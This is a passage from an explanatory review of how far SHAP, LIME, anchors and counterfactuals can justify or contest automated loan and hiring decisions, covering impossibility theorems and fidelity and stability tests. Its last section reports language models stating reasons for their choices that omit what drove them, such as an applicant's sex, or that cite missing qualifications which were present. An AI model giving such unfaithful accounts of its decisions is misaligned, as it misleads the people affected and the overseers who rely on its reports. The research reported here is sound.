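An explanation can remove models from the set and still be worthless. The output of a decision tree is a series of flat steps, so its slope at a randomly chosen case is almost always zero. A person who learns that the slope is zero can exclude only trees with a step exactly at her case, and she learns nothing about how the tree treats anyone else. The test therefore draws a random sample $S$ of other cases and considers which combinations of outputs the remaining models could give for them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

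$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $|_S$ restricts each model to its outputs on the sample. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. This is a low bar. An explanation would pass if it settled how the model treats even a tiny group of similar applicants.

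Many explanations still fail when the set of possible models is large. The table includes anchors. An anchor is an explanation that gives a rule the applicant meets, such as "income below $30,000 and a missed payment", and the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | Any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
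| Gradient (the slope at the person's case) | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | Limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Anchor with exceptions | Any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on how fast the output changes together with the counterfactual's score |

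Two kinds of explanation avoid these limits. An anchor with no exceptions shows the decision for everyone who meets its rule. A counterfactual that is certainly the closest one shows that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant, but the usual search programs may miss the closest counterfactual.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap), so collecting more does not help. Even with the SHAP values of 10,000 applicants, an auditor who otherwise knew only that the model was a decision tree could not rule out any pattern of outputs for the next random sample.

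SHAP fails even on additive models whose curves are unrestricted trees. In these models, the SHAP value for income is exactly the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, measured from the curve's average, and that single point does not determine the rest of the curve. A bank that uses a generalised additive model should therefore publish the curves as well as each applicant's SHAP values.

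### The proof idea on a small tree

Suppose that income and debt both run from 0 to 1 and that applicants are spread evenly over all combinations. The bank's tree splits only on income, estimating the risk of default at 0.70 if income is below 0.5 and at 0.10 otherwise. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.50. The applicant, with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.6, has an estimated risk of 0.70. The average estimate is 0.40, and SHAP attributes the entire difference of 0.30 to income.

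The program calculates this from only four numbers: her own estimate, the average over everyone, the average if everyone had her income, and the average if everyone had her debt. If a change to the tree leaves these numbers the same, her explanation doesn't change.

A second applicant has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2, and the tree gives him an estimate of 0.10. We can add questions to the tree that cut out a square around him, 0.02 wide on each side, and raise the estimate inside it to 0.70. We can then offset this by lowering the estimate from 0.70 to 0.10 in an equally small square around an income of 0.1 and a debt of 0.9. The overall average is still 0.40, and neither square contains anyone with the first applicant's exact income or debt, so her SHAP values stay the same. But the bank now refuses the second applicant. The same method works for any finite number of other people,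 so her explanation is consistent with any pattern of decisions about them.

If the applicant had known that the tree had only one question, she could have ruled out the altered tree, which is five questions deep. She could also have worked out from her SHAP values, which are zero for debt but not for income, that the question must be about income and that debt makes no difference to anybody.

When trees are deeper, the conclusions can be weaker. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ end points, and the proof of the positive result relies on a sample large enough to use all of them. A tree with ten questions can have 1,024 end points, so an explanation might pass the test by excluding only certain combinations of outputs for about a thousand people, which would be of little use to an applicant.

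An explanation that fails the test can still be useful. An applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have been enough may need no other information if she gets that raise and the rest of her file stays the same. The explanation counts as uninformative because it establishes the model's output at only one point, which a random sample of continuous data will almost never include. She cannot infer from it that $5,200 more would also be enough.

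### What "no better than random guessing" refers to

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied the conclusion that people most often draw from a SHAP value, namely whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2024. Its main theorem covers every method with two properties. The method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference average:

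$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each input, the value it gives each input depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the person's case.

The theorem also assumes that some of the reference group lies outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about, and that the set of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which can behave in any chosen way near her. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second assumption. SHAP gives the right direction for linear models, which do not meet it.

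The problem appears even in a model whose only input is income. Completeness then forces income's SHAP value to equal the applicant's estimate minus the average. If her estimated chance of repayment is 0.60 and the average is 0.40, income gets a value of 0.20. Near her income, the estimate could still be either rising or falling as income increases, because the model's estimates for people with very different incomes can offset this and keep the average at 0.40. The general proof uses the same freedom to show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the set has both.

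A person who reads the SHAP values has to follow some rule for deciding between "rises" and "falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that she correctly answers "rises", and let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that she correctly answers "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every rule

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

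Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0. No way of reading SHAP values guarantees a better pair. "Random guessing" refers to what can be guaranteed across all the models in the set, so it does not imply that SHAP gives the wrong direction for half the applicants at a real bank.

The same theorem applies to whether the model responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe because an input with a Shapley value of zero can still strongly affect the output near the case in question.

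Two further results suggest that the problem extends beyond rare, contrived models. In a family of simple curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable reference group, the SHAP value had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They moved each input by up to 10% of its range and compared the real change in output with the change implied by the explanations. SHAP was close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

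Their alternative is to run the model again with different inputs. Suppose that its output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and that an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$. If he tries $n$ random values, he never raises a false alarm, and he detects a real effect with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

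With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change at once, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. The limit on the rate of change makes this method work, but the impossibility proof for SHAP holds even with such a limit.

### Irrelevant inputs with large Shapley values

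In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision. An input in none of these sets is irrelevant, because fixing the values in any one set guarantees the decision whatever value that input takes.

Their example is a tree with four yes-or-no inputs. It outputs 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ equals 1. The inputs are abstract, but a bank could use such a rule to flag a file for manual checking if the applicant is not an employee ($x_1 = 0$) and exactly one of three documents is missing. If an applicant is not an employee and has no missing documents, the tree does not flag her file. It would not flag the file if she were an employee either, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. It would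 flag the file if any one document were missing.

| Input | Relevant to this decision? | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Not an employee ($x_1$) | No | 0.1719 |
| Each document present ($x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$) | Yes | −0.1198 |

The irrelevant input has the largest value because SHAP also counts each input's effect when the documents are unknown. The tree flags 3 of the 16 possible files, and all 3 are among the 8 from outsiders. Learning that the applicant is an outsider therefore doubles the expected output, even though it makes no difference once her documents are known to be complete.

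Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. For 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one by Shapley value in at least one of the function's 16 cases, and for 1.9% an irrelevant input ranked first in at least one case. As a share of all cases, the rates are at most about 10% and 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that a training program would be unlikely to produce. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem persists with more inputs, but does not establish how common it is in trained models. According to the pair's earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a relevant input can also receive a Shapley value of exactly zero, which could lead someone to overlook it.

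Marques-Silva and Huang at first concluded that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed for explaining models. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which they wrote with a colleague, attributes the flaws only to the value function, which in SHAP is the expected output for each set of known inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces it with a function modelled on those game theorists use to measure voting power. Such a function gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not. With this change, each document in the example receives one third and employee status receives nothing. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires an input to score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

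The repair changes what the values measure. They no longer divide up the gap between the applicant's estimate and an average, so they would not show a loan officer how far each fact moved the applicant's score. Computing them also requires a program to prove which sets of inputs guarantee the decision, and Marques-Silva and Huang concede that this kind of reasoning can be computationally demanding. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) treats the value function as a choice that depends on the application. On that view, SHAP's result about the employee is correct for someone asking which facts generally make a flag more likely, but misleading for the applicant asking why the bank did not flag her.

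No choice of value function solves the problem of closely correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose again that one version of a model depends on income and an equally accurate one on rent. If the bank retrains the model and gets the other version, a faithful ranking will change, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid this only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

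### What an explanation can prove in a dispute

An applicant contesting a refusal needs evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Neglected overruling evidence |
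| Epistemic contestability | By the bank's own cut-off, people with her true details should get the loan | Incorrect input values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | Counterfactuals, anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for someone similar is off | LIME |

An applicant can prove something with an explanation in the lower half only by combining it with a rule of thumb that is true in her case. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. A LIME explanation can conflict with the rule that having more of a favorable attribute should not hurt an applicant, and an anchor can conflict with the view that certain facts are enough to justify approving someone.

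Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict implies an error near the applicant, provided that LIME's formula fits closely enough and that the anchor and the conflicting reason apply to enough of the same cases. They then give a counterexample to show that the decision about the applicant herself need not be wrong. Let $x$ be a single input between 0 and 1, let the true probability of repayment be $x$, and let the cut-off be 0.5. The model's estimate is $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ otherwise. It gives an applicant at 0.20 an estimate of 0.40 and refuses her, which is the correct decision because her true probability is 0.20. It would approve someone at 0.26 with an estimate of 0.52, even though that person's true probability is only 0.26. Because such a small change reverses the decision, the applicant may well feel that the bank has treated her inconsistently, and it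 has, but its mistake is approving the person at 0.26.

LIME helps even less in this example. At $x = 0.6$, it correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability rises. The estimate of 0.8 is too high, but the model is right to approve this person and everyone whose $x$ is within 0.1 of hers.

Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a deep decision tree on 1,000 German credit records. The tree produced the absurd result mentioned earlier, rejecting an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 when it would have accepted her for a larger loan of 1,382.

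**Predictive multiplicity.** Suppose that the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting numbers, and 30 of them approve the applicant. If approval is right, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 30 are. So at least 30% of models made in this way decide her case wrongly:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse}\}$$

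Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a split grounds for contesting the decision unless the bank has good reason to prefer the model it used. But the bound does not show which decision is correct, and 70 of the 100 models here produce a refusal, so the split seems a better reason for human review than for automatic approval. Even if all 100 models agreed, the decision could be wrong, because they could all have learned the same fault from the data, as the pneumonia models probably did with asthma.

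Incorrect input values give an applicant a more decisive ground for challenging a refusal. The bank's records may contain an old employment status, a debt counted twice or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. If she proves the true values and the model approves her on them, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model. To show this, she needs to see the data the bank holds about her and run the model on the corrected values.

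Neglected overruling evidence lies outside the model's inputs. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce dated drafts and a version history, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but this holds in general only if the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and further evidence splits a group with a 92% chance into halves with chances of 89% and 95%. The bank will now refuse the first half, most of whom would have repaid. The extra evidence still makes the bank's decisions fit its own policy better, and the argument for reversal depends on that fit. In practice, the bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone of how much it matters.

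Huang and Grote set a lower standard for counterfactuals. They require only enough information to trigger a review of a decision, rather than enough to overturn it. An error near the applicant's case might meet that standard, so the two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

A counterfactual can sometimes directly reveal a fault in the decision about an applicant. If the model would have offered her an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has a strong complaint even if some other change would also have got her the interview. (Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections like this aside.) But she has to test the right change, which may be a combination. A model might reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. Two characteristics give three combinations to test, and five yes-or-no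 characteristics give 31. An employer that selects the counterfactuals itself can leave out those that would support a complaint.

Other cases require expertise. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan man whom a model places at high risk of chronic fatigue, with a counterfactual stating that his risk would be lower if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, and his diagnosis is the evidence, but he can connect the two only if he knows a fair amount about nutrition and blood disorders.

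For these reasons, Huang and Grote propose that people choose several counterfactual queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the model. They accept that the organisation would have to limit the number of queries, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same on a larger scale, by running the model repeatedly.

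### Facts that would make an explanation informative

These impossibility theorems concern what a person can conclude when the model might be any member of a large set. They do not show that the explanations of a particular model are wrong. If a bank's model is smooth and nearly additive, a SHAP value or a LIME coefficient may point in the right direction for almost everyone. An applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether her bank's model is like this, but the bank could find out and tell her. Günther and colleagues also consider only what an explanation excludes with certainty, and leave probable conclusions to future work.

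A limit on tree depth is the easiest fact to state, and it need not reduce accuracy. On the German credit data, a tree limited to three questions classified about 73% of test cases correctly, compared with 68% for the unrestricted tree that produced the absurd result about larger loans. In a boosted model, a limit of one question per tree makes the model additive, so income has the same effect on the score regardless of the applicant's debts. She would learn almost nothing from a limit of ten questions on each of five hundred trees.

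If a model's output changes smoothly, an applicant can apply an explanation to other cases within a known distance. Suppose that the estimated chance of repayment never changes by more than 0.01 for each $1,000 of income, and that the bank approves estimates above 0.50. An applicant with an income of $40,000 gets 0.47, and the bank tells her that she would get 0.56 with $50,000. With everything else unchanged, she then knows that the bank would refuse her at any income from $37,000 to $43,000 and approve her at any income above $44,000 and below $56,000. Without the limit on how fast the estimate changes, she would know the decision at only those two incomes. Decision trees and random forests have no such limit, because their output jumps at each cut-off between branches.

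Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the estimate. Günther and colleagues prove no theorem about it, but its benefit follows directly from the definition. If the model is monotonic in income and would approve the applicant with $5,000 more, it would also approve her with any larger raise. If it is monotonic in every input, it would approve everyone who is at least as good as that counterfactual in all respects. A bank can impose this property on a forest during training, so it is probably the most practical of the three for lenders that use trees. But it restricts the model, sometimes wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes may go with unstable self-employment, in which case a lower estimate for a richer applicant could be correct.

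## Computer tests of whether explanations are accurate and consistent

The impossibility proofs do not show how well an explanation tool works on a particular model. A bank can test this on its own model before relying on LIME or SHAP, as the ICO asks.

Explanations of a black box are hard to check for accuracy because nobody knows the true reasons for its outputs. Testers can apply the tool to a readable model instead and compare its explanations with how that model works. With a real black box, they can change the inputs that the tool ranks highest and check whether the output moves more than when they change other inputs. They can also run the tool twice on the same applicant, or compare its results with those of another tool. These last two checks measure only consistency, and a tool can consistently give the wrong reason.

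### Tests on a readable model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested KernelSHAP and LIME on the explainable boosting machine from their heart attack study. This model makes predictions by adding up values that can be read from graphs, so they could calculate exactly how much each input mattered across all the people in the survey. They then used both tools to rank the inputs as if the model were a black box, and compared these rankings with the exact one.

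They measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of inputs and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On Kendall's $\tau$, identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Five inputs make ten pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two inputs agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Without ties, the share of pairs on which two rankings disagree is $(1 - \tau)/2$.

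| Tool applied to the readable model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 14% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 7% |
| LIME, any number of samples | about 0.63 | 19% |

KernelSHAP was therefore fairly accurate when it had enough samples, while extra samples did not help LIME. Kendall's tau counts a mistake among the least important inputs as heavily as one among the most important, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues also compared the ten strongest inputs. They write that LIME misidentified roughly half of them. Their reported overlap of 0.45 is the number of inputs on both top-ten lists divided by the number on either, so LIME identified about six of the ten correctly and missed about four.

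LIME may fall short partly because it defines an input's importance differently from the answer key. LIME estimates how the output changes as inputs vary around each person's values, whereas the answer key records how far each input moves the output from its average. Even a perfectly calculated LIME ranking might therefore not match the key, and a hospital that reads LIME's list as the model's strongest inputs could still be misled.

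The study also reports a figure of 0.884 for TreeSHAP, but this does not measure TreeSHAP's accuracy or show that it performed best. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran TreeSHAP on a different model, XGBoost, and compared the resulting ranking with the importances in the readable model. The two models made very similar predictions but may have used related inputs differently, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real difference between the models.

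All these scores concern global rankings. Errors in individual explanations can cancel out when a tester averages over many people, so a tool could rank inputs well overall and still give one patient the wrong reasons.

### Changing the inputs that a tool ranks highest

The most favourable evidence for explanation tools comes from lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested products from seven technology companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, along with open-source versions of tools such as LIME and SHAP. They did the work at Stanford with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new financial technology. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded it. JPMorgan Chase and the vendors had an interest in the result, but the study reports both good and poor results, without identifying which company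 produced each.

The researchers built four models from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017: a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. They treated anyone with an estimated default risk above 10% as refused and sampled 3,000 of them. Each tool listed four inputs to explain each refusal, about as many reasons as US lenders usually give.

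The nearest-neighbour test looks for another applicant who closely resembles the refused person on those four inputs. If the inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. The perturbation test improves the four inputs where possible and measures how far the estimated risk falls. In both tests, the researchers compared the tools' four inputs with four chosen at random. The table gives averages, and "complex models" means XGBoost and the large neural network.

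| Result | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in estimated risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Complex models: refused applicants who would then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in estimated risk, in percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
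| Logistic regression: refused applicants who would then pass | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP clearly identified inputs that mattered to the predictions. Nearly everyone who resembled a refused applicant on the four inputs SHAP selected was also above the cut-off, and changing those inputs always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with them. LIME was barely better than chance. On logistic regression, however, LIME did better than SHAP in the perturbation test, perhaps because LIME uses a linear approximation and logistic regression is already close to linear.

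A small difference in how SHAP values were ranked also mattered. The successful versions listed the inputs with the largest positive values, which raised the applicant's estimated risk most. Other versions ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. With one of the SHAP-based tools, the model would have approved 24% of the neighbours.

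Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it identified was rarely enough to reverse a refusal. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find changes that would get each person approved within a year. The proposals succeeded for an average of 80% of applicants under logistic regression, 36% under XGBoost and 27% under the large neural network. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. Many proposals were also unrealistic. For the large neural network, 43% of the changes fell outside the range that the credit records showed over a year. A tool can therefore identify inputs closely connected with a refusal without providing a practical way to get a loan, especially when hundreds of inputs each have a small effect.

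### Explaining a disparity and reducing it

FinRegLab's researchers repeated the tests for two other tasks that US lenders face: finding the inputs behind differences in outcomes between racial or other groups, and describing a model's overall behaviour, including how it changed on data from a later period. For each task, only some tools beat random and correlated inputs. No tool was best at everything, so a bank that has tested a tool for explaining refusals would have to test it again before using it to look for discrimination.

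Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce a disparity by identifying the inputs that contribute most to it and then dropping or adjusting them. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, that dropping those inputs made the models much less accurate without making them significantly fairer. A likely reason is that the remaining inputs carried much of the same information, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

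Automated searches did much better. One method trained the model both to predict default and to keep the gap between groups small. Varying the weight on each goal produced a series of models for a lender to choose from. Another method tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using anyone's race or sex, with a separate team left to check the results for fairness. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, the most powerful approaches to fairness did not necessarily depend on explaining the model first. An explanation might still help a lender spot an input that stands in for race, but a lender that wants smaller disparities should measure them and search directly for a better model.

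The 2023 update added the tests of overall model behaviour that the workshop paper had promised. Other researchers have since used credit data to study whether a tool gives the same answer when run again, which the project did not test.

### When tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought it pointless to compare the tools' numbers directly, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values measure different things. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

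Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two tools list the four most important inputs behind a refusal.

| Place | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (against) | Late payments (against) |
| 2 | Debt (against) | Debt (in favour) |
| 3 | Income (against) | Length of history (against) |
| 4 | Savings (in favour) | Income (against) |

Three of the four inputs are on both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement is 0.5, because only late payments and debt have the same rank on both lists. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because only late payments and income have the same sign on both. Only late payments match in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Two further measures compare how the tools order a chosen set of inputs. One is an ordinary rank correlation. The other is the share of pairs of inputs that both tools put in the same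 order, which is Kendall's tau on another scale.

The team applied six tools to models of risk scores, credit, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs instead of seven, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On photographs divided into regions, however, LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

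Two tools that disagree may both be correct, because each may measure something different, but someone still has to choose which explanation the applicant gets. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 other people, a mixture of academics and industry practitioners, and asked which they would rely on. Many preferred a tool because of its theory or recent publication, or because its result matched their intuition. Fourteen said they had encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled method therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

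Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. A doctor who chose the tool that agreed with medical knowledge would have rejected the one that revealed the asthma pattern.

The lending study suggests that fidelity is a better basis for choosing a tool. Blattner and Spiess found that tools with high fidelity also agreed more with each other. On the complex models, two SHAP tools that used the largest positive values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. For logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1. Some conflicts were trivial, such as one tool listing payments 30 days late and another listing payments 60 days late. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader kinds of information, the SHAP tools' average on the complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. Sorting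 the inputs only by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but there were just four types, so even unrelated lists would often have matched.

### Running the same tool again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and applicant the same and changed only the random sample of 100 people that SHAP used as its reference group. In their opening example, a neural network predicts with high confidence that an applicant is a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP lists the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons, while another lists her savings, her current account and her credit history.

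That example is extreme. For the same type of neural network, the leading reason stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs on the German credit data and on a small diabetes dataset. On a larger credit dataset, it stayed first in only 70% of runs, and pairs of runs disagreed on the leading reason 42.9% of the time. Choosing the reference sample more carefully reduced this disagreement to 32.0%. Rankings could be unstable even when the model was confident about its prediction.

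The SHAP values hardly changed. If the top two inputs have values of 0.101 and 0.099, a tiny change can reverse their order, and an applicant who receives only a ranked list sees a different main reason. A check that compares only the sizes of the values would miss this. A lender could reduce the problem by reporting near ties as ties, though it would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

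Reducing the reference group to a few typical cases also made repeated runs more alike. But on the larger credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on all the training data by more than the team's benchmark. The lender's explanations would be consistent, but they would compare applicants with a different reference group. For forests and boosted trees, TreeSHAP with a fixed reference group avoids sampling noise.

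Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the Taiwanese credit card data, changing only the random starting number. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. SHAP's global ranking was consistent for some inputs but not others, depending on their importance. A bank that updates its model every few months can therefore expect some stated reasons to change, and some of those changes may reflect real differences between the models.

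LIME is usually less stable than SHAP. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME lower stability scores than SHAP on data about credit, telephone customers and staff turnover, and found that its explanations were most stable for random forests. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP generally more stable. In the same tests, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, had results close to those of a random explainer.

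An explanation can be stable because it leaves out the same information every time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how LIME and SHAP explanations changed when numerical inputs were grouped into bands, much as a lender might replace exact ages with age ranges. LIME's values changed less than SHAP's, with a median normalised change of 0.0072 compared with 0.0199. But LIME's formulas fitted the model poorly. A typical formula accounted for only about 54% of the variation in the model's outputs near the case, and one in five accounted for less than half.

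### Reasons that language models state

Organisations have also begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to screen job applications and make similar decisions. These models can write out reasons for their own choices without a separate explanation tool. However, these reasons are more text from the same model, and they may not match what produced the choice.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which include something that did not. In one of its examples, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives the woman a 74% chance of being better qualified. If her sex affected that figure and the model mentioned only her problem-solving skills, the explanation would be incomplete, and the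 employer might never notice the discrimination.

Stated reasons contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. The explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model, so even the best left about two thirds uncorrected. Larger models' explanations helped more within one model family, but commercial models showed no clear trend with size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on a harder task, writing a small change to the input that would reverse their own prediction. Larger models succeeded much more often.

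Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the kind of reason a rejected job applicant might receive. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. A model chose one and explained what was missing from another's profile. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An employer using a system with the same fault would tell some applicants that they lacked qualifications listed on their CVs.

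Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it to the candidate's profile and asked the model again. If the model's stated reason was genuine, adding the fact should raise the rejected candidate's chance of being chosen more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would. This happened in one version of the experiment, but two others did not clearly confirm it. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The models were small, with up to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

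Language models can also explain decisions that other systems make. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 models the rules and facts behind refusals, including refusals of food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family has too much money to qualify for public housing and also owns a suitable home, either of which alone disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit. If the family spends down its savings and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

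This fault was common even though the reasons given were true. Among explanations that fully stated at least one correct ground for a refusal with several grounds, 37% cited only facts that could not lead to approval however they were changed. The strongest commercial models' explanations could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of such cases. Extra reasoning greatly improved several open models, but most reasoning models still fell below 80% when there were four or more independent grounds. Asking the models for every ground helped. The same problem would arise with the lending model that Rudin describes, where an applicant who meets three conditions for refusal needs to see all three.

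Arunkumar V also found that checking whether the reasons were correct was almost useless for spotting this failure. Asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work was much more effective. A bank could test its own refusal letters the same way, by changing the facts that a letter mentions and rerunning the decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing fidelity tests do not suit language models, because asking for an explanation can change the decision and repeated runs can produce different answers. An employer can test whether sex affects its system's choices by repeatedly submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the results, without asking the model for reasons. None of these experiments used a lender's, employer's or hospital's live system.

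### From test results to real refusals

A bank has to test an explanation tool on its own model and applicants rather than just take the tool's score from a published study. Hwang and colleagues found that the same version of SHAP was stable on one credit dataset and unstable on another, and the German data often used in this research contains only about 1,000 loans. Testing can be expensive. A single run explaining 9,000 cases took Hwang's team about 24 hours on a powerful processor, and a stability test needs several runs.

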